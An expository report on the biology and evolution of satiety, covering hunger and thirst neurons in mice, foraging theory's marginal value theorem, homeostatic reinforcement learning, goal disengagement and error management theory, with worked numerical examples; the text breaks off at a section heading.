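# Why desires recede, and why the urge to acquire often outruns the urge to stop

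## How a desire begins, ends and returns

Hunger, thirst and many other human desires fade once a person has met them. The fading is temporary, since hunger returns within hours, and it is often incomplete. People keep eating after they have had what they need, and a pay rise that once looked generous soon looks ordinary. These patterns raise the questions of why evolution produced desires that fade at all, and why the urge to acquire so often seems stronger, or quicker to return, than the urge to stop. In this report, "the asymmetry" refers to that apparent difference between the two urges. Designers of artificial agents face a similar problem, because they must decide whether an agent can ever have enough.

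Eating is the easiest case to begin with because physiologists can measure when it starts and stops, and in mice they can switch some of the responsible nerve cells on and off.

### From one meal to the next

An appetitive drive is a motivational state, such as hunger or thirst, that pushes an animal to seek something and take it. According to the University of Basel's *The Foundations of Cognition*, the American psychologist Wallace Craig, who studied pigeons, described an appetite in 1918 as a state of agitation that lasts while the thing sought is missing and ends with the act of consuming it. *Lateral hypothalamus and eating* (Cheon, Park and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between an appetitive phase of searching for food and approaching it, which is flexible and depends on learning, and a consummatory phase of biting, chewing and swallowing, which is largely innate.

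In mice, much of hunger depends on AgRP neurons, a small group of cells at the base of the brain named after a protein they release. They grow more active as an animal goes without food, partly because ghrelin, a hormone from the stomach, rises and leptin, a hormone from fat cells, falls. Recordings from awake mice show that these neurons fall quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite, but the mouse still eats. This contradicted the older view, summarised in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, that the neurons stay active until a meal restores the hormones to their previous levels, and that the desire to eat then goes away.

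Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019), in *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, looked for what keeps a mouse eating after its AgRP neurons fall silent. They used light to switch the neurons on for fifteen minutes with no food in the cage, switched the light off, and then let the mice eat. Normal mice ate a great deal. Mice that lacked neuropeptide Y (NPY), one of three chemical messengers the neurons release, ate no more than they would have without the light, while blocking either of the other two messengers made no difference. By varying how long the light stayed on and how long food was delayed, the researchers estimated that the drive to eat builds in about four minutes and decays over about 47. When they alternated two minutes of light with two minutes without it, normal mice ate steadily throughout, but mice without NPY stopped within seconds of the light going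 off. Hunger therefore outlasts the activity of the neurons that produce it. The silencing of AgRP neurons cannot by itself explain why an ordinary meal ends, because they are already silent when it starts. According to *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation*, they stay silent only if feedback from the gut confirms that the animal has eaten.

Eating also partly sustains itself. Cheon and colleagues describe a group of cells, called MCH neurons, whose activity rises further once a mouse starts to eat. Stimulating them prolongs a bout of eating but does not start one.

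Satiation is the process that ends a bout of consumption. Ly, Oh and colleagues (2023) studied two kinds of cell that contribute to it in the lower brainstem of mice, in *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem*. One kind, PRLH neurons, responded to the taste of food within seconds of the first lick, and their activity fell within seconds of the last. When the researchers stimulated these neurons each time a mouse licked, the average burst of licking shrank from 111 licks to 23. When mice had two bottles of the same liquid food and drinking from the preferred one triggered the stimulation, they switched almost completely to the other bottle but drank just as much in total. PRLH neurons therefore seem to slow eating by making food briefly less attractive, without making the animal full.

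GCG neurons, by contrast, responded to stretching of the stomach and intestine and tracked how much a mouse had eaten over several minutes. Stimulating them for an hour before any food arrived cut later intake from 2.5 millilitres to 0.8, while doing the same to PRLH neurons had no effect. This lasting suppression is satiety, the state after consumption in which desire stays low before returning.

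Satiation determines how large a meal is, and satiety determines how soon the next one comes, as *Satiation and Stress-Induced Hypophagia* explains. Satiation does not require the forebrain, since rats still end their meals after researchers sever it from the brainstem. In intact animals, though, the forebrain strongly influences how much they eat before stopping. *Gastrointestinal Contributions to the Postprandial Experience* calls the distinction between satiation and satiety more semantic than physiological, and treats hunger and satiety as opposite directions of one sensation. The mouse results give this view some support, because stimulating GCG neurons during licking both cut short the current bout of eating and delayed later ones. The two terms are still useful, if only because meal size and the time between meals are measured separately.

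How much a full stomach explains why an animal stops eating is less clear than it used to be. In the preprint *Cellular coding of ingestion in the caudal brainstem*, Ly, Yi and colleagues (2026) recorded single cells in the same part of the mouse brain. When food went straight into the stomach, activity built up slowly in most of the cells. When the mouse ate the same food, the build-up disappeared, and most cells responded to signals from the mouth and throat in bursts lasting seconds. If this result holds up, much of the slowing during a normal meal depends on quick signals that food is going in, and less depends on tracking how much has reached the stomach.

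If satiety depends partly on taste, someone who has eaten one food until satisfied should regain an appetite when offered a food with a different taste. People do, which is how a full diner finds room for dessert. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Hunger* describes this effect, which is usually called sensory-specific satiety.

*Hunger and Satiety Mechanisms and Their Potential Exploitation* describes satiety as ending when the signals from digestion wane. One of these signals is PYY, a hormone from the large intestine, which begins to rise about fifteen minutes after a person eats, peaks at about an hour and can stay high for six hours after a large meal. Another hormone, ghrelin, rises before meals and falls within the first hour afterwards. No single hormone seems to determine when hunger returns. Mice that lack ghrelin, for example, have normal intervals between meals, according to *Ghrelin*.

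The desire for food can also fade without eating. *Diurnal Intermittent Fasting during Ramadan* cites an experiment in which six volunteers fasted for 33 hours and their levels of the hormone ghrelin fell over the 24 hours of measurement. These measurements from six people don't establish what they felt. The term "desire recession" is useful because it covers any fading of a desire, whether the person satisfied it or found it out of reach.

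### Three claims that go under one name

The claim that the urge to acquire outruns the urge to stop can mean three different things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

People who say the urge to acquire outruns the urge to stop may mean that the body resists a shortage harder than a surplus. Macmillan argues that natural selection left humans with excellent defences against weight loss and rather poor ones against obesity. Leptin offers a partial physiological explanation. Fat cells release it in proportion to the fat they hold, and it reduces appetite, but only up to a certain level. Most overweight people are already above that level, and extra leptin has no effect. As evidence that the body resists loss, the chapter cites a woman who dieted from 312 pounds to 192 and stayed there on 1,000 to 1,200 calories a day, less than half what most women could eat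 at that weight without gaining. This one extreme case shows that the body can resist loss, but not whether it resists gain any less. Finding out would require making people gain weight as well as lose it.

Chen and colleagues estimated a 47-minute decay of hunger in mice, and Ly and colleagues produced tens of minutes of satiety. These figures cannot show which state lasts longer in an animal left alone, because the experimenters chose how much light to give in each case.

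A different claim, about accuracy, is that people do stop, but only after exceeding what they need. The urge to stop might be very strong but arrive late. Macmillan's evidence on variety fits this claim: laboratory animals offered several flavors of food eat more and grow fatter than animals offered only one, even when the foods are nutritionally identical. But "need" is hard to define. An animal that eats more on an autumn day than it burns is not making a mistake if winter is coming, so anyone who claims that people overshoot has to specify the target.

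The third claim is that satisfaction fades sooner than the person expected. For example, a buyer may expect a new car to please them for years but stop noticing it within months. Psychologists call this fading of pleasure hedonic adaptation. Hunger that returns four hours after lunch is not an example, because the body keeps burning energy and people expect to get hungry again. The physiology of a single meal does not bear directly on this claim.

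A heating system shows how problems of strength, accuracy and duration can occur separately. If a house has a powerful furnace and a weak air conditioner, the problem is strength. If the thermostat reads two degrees too low, the house will be too warm even when the two machines are well matched, and the problem is accuracy. If a resident expects the warmth to feel delightful all evening but stops noticing it after ten minutes, the resident has misjudged duration, even though all the equipment works.

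### How a mechanism works and why selection kept it

Neurons and hormones explain how a meal starts and stops, but not why humans have those neurons and hormones rather than others. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, traces the distinction between these two kinds of explanation to the biologist Ernst Mayr and to Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, who expanded it into four questions in 1963. Two concern the individual: how a trait works, and how it develops over a lifetime. Two concern the lineage: what the trait's evolutionary history is, and how variations in it affected fitness (success in leaving descendants). Nesse's example is fever. A full explanation includes the mechanisms that trigger it and raise body temperature, as well as its evolutionary history and the advantage it gave.

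The NPY experiment explains how hunger can outlast the sight of food. It does not show whether mice with this lasting hunger left more offspring than mice whose hunger vanished at once, or why they would have. One possible reason is that an animal has to keep wanting food while it eats, but the experiment did not test this.

Explaining a behaviour by selection also does not imply that the animal has a purpose. Mayr asked why a warbler at his house in New Hampshire set off south one August night. According to *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, he answered that ancestors with the same heritable behaviour had reproduced successfully. Neither the bird nor a person reaching for a second helping needs to be trying to have descendants.

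Answers to different questions can both be right, and *Through Time and Across Traits* recalls Tinbergen's view that many disputes dissolve once the parties notice that they were answering different ones. Rival answers to the same question are another matter. Suppose that the urge to stop eating really is weaker than the urge to start. At least four kinds of evolutionary explanation are available:

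- The weakness may be an adaptation, which means that selection favoured it because of what it did for its bearers.
- It may be a by-product of something else that selection favoured. Blood is red because haemoglobin is red, and haemoglobin spread because it carries oxygen, not because of its colour.
- It may result from decay. Once a mechanism stops mattering to survival, selection no longer removes faulty versions of it. Humans descend from animals that could make their own vitamin C and lost the ability, probably because their diet supplied plenty.
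- It may be a mismatch, in which an intact mechanism misfires in a new environment. Newly hatched sea turtles find the water by crawling towards the brightest horizon, and near a town that can lead them to the street lamps.

Decay and mismatch are easy to confuse because in both cases a brake that once worked now fails. If the old conditions came back, only a brake that was still intact should work again. Macmillan reports that obesity is common among Pima Indians in Arizona and almost absent among their close relatives in Mexico, who live mainly on grains and vegetables. This difference suggests mismatch, but it could also appear if the brake had decayed, because few people have the chance to overeat where rich food is hard to get. A better test would be to give people the older kinds of food in unlimited amounts and see when they stopped eating.

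### What counts as evidence

Evolutionary explanations are easy to invent. Macmillan's chapter offers a typical one, that satiety mechanisms are less robust than hunger mechanisms because scarcity was a much bigger problem than abundance for most of human history, and far more people died of starvation than of obesity. This may well be true, but the difference in deaths doesn't establish it, since few people would have died of obesity if satiety had worked well. The weakness of satiety doesn't support the explanation either, because a writer could have explained the opposite result just as easily by pointing to predators that catch slow, heavy animals.

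A formal model improves on this by making its author state the disadvantages. If body fat lowers the risk of starving and raises the risk of capture, one can calculate how much fat minimizes the total risk, and how that amount should change when food becomes less predictable or predators more common. The calculation shows that the reasoning is consistent, and comparing species is one way to test whether real animals follow it. *On aims and methods of psychiatry* describes this method as studying the similarities and differences between related species together with their ecological conditions. If food shortage explains a weak urge to stop eating, species with a steady food supply should tend to have a stronger one. Several close relatives provide less evidence than the same number of distantly related species, because they may have inherited the trait from a single ancestor.

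Researchers could help distinguish two explanations for an animal's fat by making its food supply erratic while keeping the total the same. If the fat is insurance against shortage, and the animal can adjust the amount, it should put on more. If the animal is fat merely because a mechanism that limited its fat has decayed, there is no particular reason to expect that adjustment.

Researchers have taken four explanations of this asymmetry seriously. The first is that running short harmed human ancestors more than having too much, so selection favoured a strong urge to acquire and a weaker urge to stop. The second is that the limits on eating once worked but have since failed, either because they decayed or because the environment changed. The third is that satisfaction fades because its fading guides choice and learning, which depend on the difference between the reward an animal receives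 and the reward it expected (the reward prediction error). The fourth is that wanting and liking come from different brain systems, so wanting can persist after the pleasure has gone. This explanation concerns mechanism and could be true alongside any of the others. The first two are harder to reconcile, because in the first the urge to stop was always weak, while in the second the limits on eating once worked.

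## Why desires recede at all

All four explanations assume that an animal can gain by stopping, for three uncontroversial reasons. First, continuing to eat brings less benefit over time, because berries get harder to find as a bush empties and the tenth mouthful does less for a hungry animal than the first. Second, excess does harm, since a heavy meal slows an animal that may have to run, and too much water dilutes the salts in its blood. Third, an animal at the bush is usually not drinking, mating or sleeping, and the longer it stays, the less time it has for them.

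In 1988 the ecologist Joel Brown put much of this into one rule, which *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) describes. A forager should leave a source of food when its rate of harvest falls to the sum of the effort of foraging, the danger from predators and the value of missed opportunities, all measured in energy. If those come to 2, 1 and 3 units a minute, the animal should leave once its harvest drops to 6. As the rule predicts, kangaroo rats and fox squirrels used a patch of food less when the danger or the missed opportunities grew. The sum leaves out harm from excess, though it could be added as another term.

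### The marginal value theorem

Missed opportunities are the hardest of these drawbacks to measure. In 1976 the biologist Eric Charnov found a way to measure them when the alternative is more of the same food elsewhere. His marginal value theorem concerns an animal that feeds in patches, such as bushes, separated by empty ground. To get the most food per minute over the long run, the animal should leave a patch when its rate of gain there falls to the average rate for the whole habitat. That average includes travel time, as the review *Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience* makes explicit.

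Suppose an animal has gained 10√t units of food after t minutes in a patch, and walking to the next patch takes 4 minutes. The first minute brings 10 units, the second about 4.1, the third 3.2, the fourth 2.7 and the fifth 2.4. The average rate over a full cycle of walking and feeding is 10√t / (t + 4), and the rate of gain at time t is the slope of the gain curve, 5/√t. The average is highest when the two rates are equal, which gives t + 4 = 2t, so the best stay is 4 minutes. The animal then collects 20 units every 8 minutes, or 2.5 a minute, the same rate the patch is yielding when it leaves.

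| Minutes in patch | Food gained | Minutes including travel | Food per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 8 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 26.5 | 11 | 2.41 |
| 16 | 40.0 | 20 | 2.00 |

The animal leaves while there is still food in the patch and while it could still eat more. If the walk took 9 minutes instead of 4, the best stay would be 9 minutes (with this gain curve it always equals the travel time), and the average gain would drop to about 1.7 units a minute. So how much food is enough at one bush depends partly on how far away the next one is.

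In the table, an animal that leaves 3 minutes early loses 20% of the best rate, while one that leaves 3 minutes late loses about 4%. A forager that can't time its departure exactly therefore has a reason to err on the late side. Leaving after the first minute lowers the rate as much as staying until the sixteenth.

The imbalance depends on this gain curve and on counting errors in minutes, so it does not give animals a general reason to be slow to stop. It disappears when errors are measured as proportions, since staying a quarter of the best time and staying four times the best time both lower the rate by 20%. Other curves reverse it. Suppose that food comes at a steady 5 units a minute for 4 minutes, after which each further minute subtracts 5 units from the total because a predator has had time to approach. The best stay is still 4 minutes and the best rate is still 2.5 units a minute.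 Leaving 3 minutes early now cuts the rate to 1, and leaving 3 minutes late cuts it further, to about 0.45.

### Do animals stay too long?

Animals broadly follow the theorem. *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions* describes some classic tests in which great tits stayed longer in artificial trees when the trees were further apart, and hummingbirds left a patch of flowers once their nectar intake reached the calculated threshold.

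The theorem predicts the exact timing of departures less well, and the animals' usual error is to stay too long. Nonacs collected 26 studies in which the length of animals' stays could be compared with the theorem's prediction. In 19, the animals erred mostly by staying too long. In two they erred mostly by leaving too early, in two the errors went both ways about equally, and three studies matched the prediction. (He lists seven more in which the animals' behavior didn't fit the theorem but the direction of the error was unclear.) Bluegill sunfish in ponds stayed between 4% and 157% longer than predicted, but in one experiment with starlings, 11 of 12 birds left at the predicted time. Most studies included some individuals that stayed too long and others that left too early, and Nonacs used the original researchers' calculations without checking their assumptions.

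Animals may overstay because they underestimate how good the rest of the habitat is. A blue jay experiment described in Nonacs's survey counts against this explanation, because feeding the birds beforehand made them overstay more. That result also makes it harder to treat overstaying as a sign of a strong appetite.

Nonacs suspected that the theorem left something out, and built a simulation to find out what. The simulated foragers searched patches containing 4, 8 or 12 prey items, burned energy as they went, and died if their reserves reached zero. Predators hid in some patches, so a forager that had spent a while in a patch without meeting one was probably safe there, whereas every move carried a 5% risk of death. Nonacs calculated the best decision for each combination of energy reserves, remaining food and danger, then compared the results with those of foragers that followed the theorem.

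Foragers that took their own state and the danger into account stayed in a patch at least as long as the theorem's optimum, and never did worse than foragers that followed the theorem. In the standard simulation, the theorem's followers achieved only about 21% of the survival of the other foragers. When Nonacs changed the conditions to resemble the theorem's assumptions, with the same danger everywhere and no extra risk in travelling, the figure rose to 98%. So an animal that stays longer than the theorem's optimum may be behaving sensibly if the goal is survival. How much longer it should stay depends heavily on whether danger falls with time in a patch. It would for prey of an ambush hunter, but much less for prey of a hunter that keeps moving.

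The simulated foragers that stayed longer in patches ended up with 15 to 25% less energy in reserve in the standard version of the simulation. They stayed in depleted patches because these were safe, and ate less as a result. Evidence that foragers stay too long at one source therefore doesn't by itself show that they take too much overall.

In laboratory studies, people and rodents do not always leave a patch at the most rewarding time. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, only the humans overstayed, some far more than others. They had been warned that trying to find every reward in a display would hurt their score, and neither their training results nor their answers afterwards suggested that they had misunderstood. Rats in *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* overstayed when the delay between patches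 was short but left too early when it was long. A tendency to adjust too little to changes in the delay would produce both errors, whereas a general reluctance to stop would produce only the overstaying.

Chance also plays a part. In *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, both species varied widely in when they left a patch, which fits decisions with a random element. When foragers stay too long on average, then, the result may combine a real bias with a lot of noise, and we can't separate the two from the average alone.

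### How the pull of a reward weakens

Birds don't calculate the average yield of a wood, so they need some process that makes food less attractive at roughly the right time. One such process acts on pleasure. The French physiologist Michel Cabanac described it in *Physiological Role of Pleasure* (1971). His volunteers sat in a bath that warmed or cooled the whole body and rated how pleasant it was to put a hand in water of various temperatures. When they were too hot, cold water felt pleasant, but when they were chilled, it felt unpleasant and warm water felt good. Similarly, people who had swallowed a load of sugar came to dislike the taste of sweet water over the following hour, while people who tasted the samples and spat them out went on liking them. Cabanac called this dependence of pleasure on the body's needs alliesthesia.

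Salt is a clearer example because the reversal appears in both behaviour and the brain. Rats normally avoid strong salt solutions, but they drink them avidly after a diuretic drug has drained their sodium (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*). The taste of salt also triggers a burst of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, and the size of the burst changes with the rat's sodium balance. In depleted rats, a drug that blocks sodium channels on the tongue abolishes this response.

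Lithium chloride does nothing for a sodium deficit, but it excites the same taste fibres as table salt, and sodium-depleted rats like it equally well. The taste becomes attractive because it usually accompanies sodium, and the rat has no quick way to check whether sodium is present.

#### Tiring of one thing in particular

Repetition can also weaken a reward while the need remains. One example is sensory-specific satiety, which leaves a full diner with room for dessert. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, treat this as habituation, the ordinary process by which people and animals respond less to something that keeps happening. Their best evidence is that rats will work to switch on a light but lose interest within a single session, even though a light meets no bodily need and can't fill them up.

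An animal that works less for food may be full, or it may have habituated. A new food or an unrelated surprise should restore the effort of a habituated animal but not of a physically full one. Both effects occur in people. A new food restores the effort they will make to eat, and Lloyd and colleagues cite a finding that watching television during a meal interrupts habituation and increases intake. They also cite research in which slow habituation to food predicted obesity, which suggests but doesn't establish that slow habituation causes weight gain.

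Cabanac's volunteers who spat out the sweet water kept liking it despite tasting it repeatedly, which may be compatible with habituation. Habituation is slower when the stimulus is less frequent or more intense, so spaced tastes of something very sweet might produce little of it.

Lloyd and colleagues propose that animals habituate to all rewards, but faster to some, such as a flash of light, than to others, such as food when they are hungry. If they are right, laboratory research, which mostly uses food and water with deprived animals, has concentrated on the rewards that fade most slowly. Habituation itself doesn't explain why selection would have favoured it. One plausible benefit of tiring of a particular food is a more varied diet, since an animal that ate only its favourite would be likely to miss some nutrients. Animals may lose interest in a light for a simpler reason, which is that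 a signal that has given no new information for ten minutes probably won't give any in the next minute.

#### Stopping before the need is met

Water takes many minutes to pass from the gut into the blood, so an animal that drank until its blood returned to normal would drink far too much. To study how mice avoid this, Zimmerman and colleagues recorded from cells in the subfornical organ, a small structure that monitors the concentration of the blood and drives thirst (*Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, 2016). When a thirsty mouse drank, these cells became less active within about a minute, well before the water could have changed the blood. When a mouse ate, they became more active just as quickly, before the dehydration that a dry meal causes.

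The AgRP neurons that drive hunger stop firing even earlier, at the sight of food. In both cases the brain reacts to a prediction of what the food or water will do. This lets an animal stop in time, but how accurately it stops depends on how well taste or sight predicts the later effect. That prediction failed for the rats that drank lithium chloride.

#### Sexual satiety

Sexual desire also recedes, but the benefit of stopping is harder to identify here because there is no deficit to fill. After ejaculation, most male mammals have a refractory period during which they will not or cannot mate again. It lasts minutes in rats and from minutes to many hours in men, and usually lengthens with age. A male rat that mates repeatedly with the same female eventually stops and may take days to recover, but he will often mate again sooner if a new female is introduced. Biologists call this the Coolidge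 effect. It resembles the way a new food revives appetite, and suggests that part of the decline was a loss of interest in the first female.

One explanation is that a desire recedes as the returns from acting on it fall. The standard example is the dung fly, an insect that mates on cow pats. The longer a male copulates, the more eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds fewer and takes time he could spend finding other females. In Nonacs's survey, male dung flies stopped about 14% sooner than the marginal value theorem predicts, whereas the general tendency is to stay too long. It is uncertain whether the same trade-off explains refractory periods in mammals. Another possible explanation is that sperm need time to recover.

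The mechanism is no clearer. For years the leading candidate was prolactin, a hormone that surges after ejaculation. Valente, Marques and Lima tested this in male mice (*No evidence for prolactin's involvement in the post-ejaculatory refractory period*, 2021). Raising prolactin did not make the mice less interested in mating, and blocking its release did not shorten the refractory period.

### A reward with a fixed total

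These mechanisms have a common feature: what an animal gets out of a reward depends on the state it is in. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a formula. They picture the body's condition as a set of quantities such as glucose, water and temperature, each with an ideal level, the setpoint. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from its setpoints. The reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

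reward = D(before) − D(after)

In this model, the drive D is the m-th root of the sum of the deviations from their setpoints, each raised to a power n. With a single need and n twice as large as m, the drive is the square of the deficit. For example, an animal that eats in bites of 2 units and has a deficit of 10 units starts with a drive of 100.

| Bite | Deficit afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
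|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 64 | 36 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 28 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | −2 (a surplus) | 4 | −4 |

Each bite rewards the animal less than the one before, and the sixth has a negative reward, so the animal doesn't need a separate instruction to stop.

The five positive rewards add up to 100, which is the drive the animal started with. Each bite's "after" is the next bite's "before", so the intermediate values cancel and the total is the first drive minus the last. A deficit of 10 can therefore give no more than 100 units of reward, however the animal divides its food. One bite of 10 units would give 100, and so would twenty bites of half a unit.

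The deficit returns as the body burns energy. Keramati and Gutkin count any increase in drive as a punishment, so an animal whose deficit went back to 10 would lose 100 units on the way and regain them at the next meal. It therefore gains nothing overall by starving itself to make the next meal more rewarding. If the model rewarded eating but ignored the growth of hunger, the animal would gain 100 units each time it starved itself and then ate.

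#### Why the animal should eat now

A fixed total creates a puzzle, because it seems to make timing irrelevant. If eating earns 100 whenever the animal does it, why not wait? Keramati and Gutkin's answer is that animals discount: they give less weight to rewards that come later. Suppose that each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. The five bites are then worth about 88.8 if the animal begins at once, and about 79.9 if it waits one step. They prove the general result in a few lines. For any path that ends at the setpoint, with a discount factor γ (0.9 in this example),

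discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of the drives along the way

The starting drive is fixed, so maximising the reward also minimises how far and how long the body strays from its setpoint. Without discounting (γ = 1), the last term vanishes, and a path that nearly kills the animal is valued as highly as a direct one that ends in the same place. Discounting therefore keeps the animal healthy in this model, though economists often regard it as a kind of impatience that needs excusing.

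The shape of the drive also makes a sure thing better than a gamble with the same average, because the first units of food matter most. For the animal with a deficit of 10, a certain 4 units gives a reward of 64, while an even chance of 8 units or nothing gives 48 on average. Under the same formula, one need can reduce the reward for meeting another. With n at 4 and m at 2, filling a food deficit of 2 gives a reward of 4 if the animal lacks only food. If it also has a water deficit of 10, the same meal gives a reward of about 0.08, because thirst dominates the total. The reward for eating thus already reflects the value of doing something else, so the animal doesn't need to compare the two activities.

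#### What the mouth and the stomach each contribute

The obvious objection to theories of this kind is that food or water delivered straight into the stomach or blood often fails to work as a reward, even though it reduces the need. Keramati and Gutkin discuss a 1969 experiment by the zoologist David McFarland. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. That key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth for one group and through a tube to the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key, pecked faster for a while, then slowed and stopped. The second group never switched. But when McFarland delivered water by both routes in various proportions, the total amount of water determined when the animals stopped.

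The model reproduces this by assuming that the animal uses taste to estimate what the water will do and calculates its reward from that estimate, while the deficit changes only when water arrives in the body. This assumption fits saccharin, which tastes as if it will reduce hunger but doesn't. It fits less well with the finding that thirst neurons quieten within a minute of drinking, which suggests that signals from the mouth and throat also reduce the drive, at least provisionally. Perhaps the early signal suppresses thirst briefly, and the suppression lasts only if the gut then detects water, much as AgRP neurons stay silent only if the gut detects food.

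Duriez and colleagues have since tried the model on sodium appetite. They adjusted simulated rats until they preferred sodium to potassium as strongly as real depleted rats do, and found that the model's learning signal rose with deprivation and fell with satiety, as dopamine does in the real animals. This is encouraging, but it is not a very severe test, because the model has many adjustable parts and was fitted to the behaviour of the same species. The formula also works as a training signal for machines. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) used a squared deficit to train simulated four-legged animals to balance two nutrients.

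#### Where the model falls short

In the basic model, the drive is symmetrical. A surplus of 2 is as bad as a deficit of 2, so nothing makes an animal slower to stop than to start. To produce overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, for very palatable food, which the animal receives with every bite regardless of need. If T is 8 in the example above, the reward for the sixth bite is 4 instead of −4, and the reward for the seventh is −4, so the animal stops one bite late, with a surplus of 2. To an observer, the animal would seem to defend a higher setpoint.

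The bonus not only causes one extra bite but, more seriously, stops the rewards from cancelling, because each bite brings 8 units that no later punishment takes back. An animal that kept burning off its food and eating more could collect the bonus forever. An animal can finish satisfying the original desire because the total reward is fixed, and the total is no longer fixed once part of the reward stops depending on need.

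Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated quantity, and that extending it to social rewards or novelty is an open problem. Nobody has found a setpoint for praise, for example. The theory also has trouble explaining why Lloyd and colleagues' rats lost interest in a light they had worked for, since the light filled no deficit.

### Giving up on what is out of reach

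A desire can also fade because the animal fails to satisfy it. In McFarland's experiment, both groups stopped pecking the green key once it no longer produced water, and the animals that received water only through the tube gave up on both keys, presumably while still thirsty. They gave up a means of getting water, but their thirst could not safely fade, because nothing substitutes for water. Many human goals do have substitutes. Someone who can't have a particular job or partner can often find another, and each month spent on the hopeless one is lost to that search. Charnov's theorem measures this kind of loss, and it implies that an animal should leave a patch that yields nothing.

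In *Consequences of commitment to and disengagement from incentives* (1975), the psychologist Eric Klinger described how people give up goals. When something blocks a goal a person is committed to, they first try harder. If that fails, they may become angry, then low and apathetic, until the goal loses its hold and they recover. On this account, a spell of depression is a normal stage in letting go. In *Is Depression an Adaptation?* (2000), Randolph Nesse suggested that low mood may be useful when effort is likely to be dangerous or wasted, because it holds a person back from further effort. He did not claim that severe depression is useful. The capacity for low mood could be an adaptation while many of its extreme forms are failures of regulation, just as the capacity for pain is useful but chronic pain usually isn't.

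In *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (2003), Carsten Wrosch and colleagues asked people how easily they reduce their effort and let go of their commitment when they have to give up a goal. Those who found it easier tended to report greater well-being, as did those who readily took up new goals. *Depressive Symptoms Can Be Useful* (2009), by Wrosch and Gregory Miller, comes closest to testing Klinger's sequence. They followed adolescent girls for about a year and a half. Girls with more depressive symptoms at the start became better at letting go of goals over time, and those who became better at it went on to have fewer symptoms.

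The order of events fits the theory, but the evidence comes from one modest sample of girls of a similar age. The study was also observational, so something else, such as growing up or a change at home, could have produced both the recovery and the new ease in letting go. Later research has found that the link between disengagement and well-being is weak on average. Depressed people also often brood for months over a loss they can do nothing about, instead of letting go. Defenders of the theory can reply that these people are stuck in the middle of the process. They may be right, but unless they specify in advance how long the process should take, almost no result could count against the theory.

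The questionnaires are also limited in a more basic way for studying desire, because they measure general habits of effort and commitment, and a person can give up both and still want the goal. Someone may stop applying to medical school, settle into other work and still want to be a doctor ten years later.

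## First view: running short cost more than having too much

An animal that runs out of fat reserves dies, while one that carries too much fat is slower and burns more energy but may live for years. The basic drive-reduction model, in which a surplus is exactly as bad as a deficit of the same size, is therefore probably wrong for body fat. The first explanation of why the urge to acquire often outruns the urge to stop starts from this difference in harm.

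### Making the cheaper mistake

The general form of the argument is error management theory, which Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, used to explain a wide range of biases in human judgement. An animal that sees a long thin shape in the grass can make two mistakes. It can jump away from a stick, which wastes a little energy, or it can ignore a snake. Sticks and snakes look alike, so any change that makes one mistake rarer makes the other more common. Haselton and Nettle take a rule from signal detection theory for how much evidence the animal should need before it jumps:

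p(evidence | snake) / p(evidence | stick) > [p(stick) × cost of a false alarm] / [p(snake) × cost of a miss]

The left side measures how much better the evidence fits a snake than a stick. Suppose that nine in ten such shapes are sticks, and that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 50. The right side is then 9/50, or 0.18, so the animal should jump even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to look like that. If a miss does only 1 unit of harm, the right side is 9, and the animal should jump only if a snake is more than nine times as likely as a stick to look like that. Under this theory, the animal should therefore lean toward the less harmful mistake, after allowing for how common snakes and sticks are, rather than always being cautious.

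In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) applies the same reasoning to the body's defences, such as anxiety, pain, vomiting and cough. If running from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should run whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. When the chance is close to 1%, about 99 in 100 flights are unnecessary, even though nothing is wrong with the animal. Similarly, people tolerate a smoke detector's false alarms because it also detects real fires.

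An animal can favour the less costly error without misjudging the odds, just as a person can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. McKay and Efferson distinguish bias in behaviour from bias in belief, and argue that only the second is a new claim of error management theory. A bias in behaviour also doesn't have to be inherited. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) reports a model and an experiment with people in which unequal costs in the present were enough to make less costly errors more frequent.

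Selection can also make an animal better at telling the two situations apart. According to a formal analysis in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, the best amount of bias depends on the difference between the harms of the two errors, while the best investment in accuracy depends on their sum. If starving and being too fat are both dangerous, we should expect animals to sense their own reserves accurately as well as to be biased towards eating.

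An animal eating a meal can stop too soon or too late. It isn't obvious that stopping too soon is the more dangerous mistake, since no animal dies of skipping one mouthful. Comparing the two requires working out how much harm each does over a lifetime.

### A forager that can starve or be eaten

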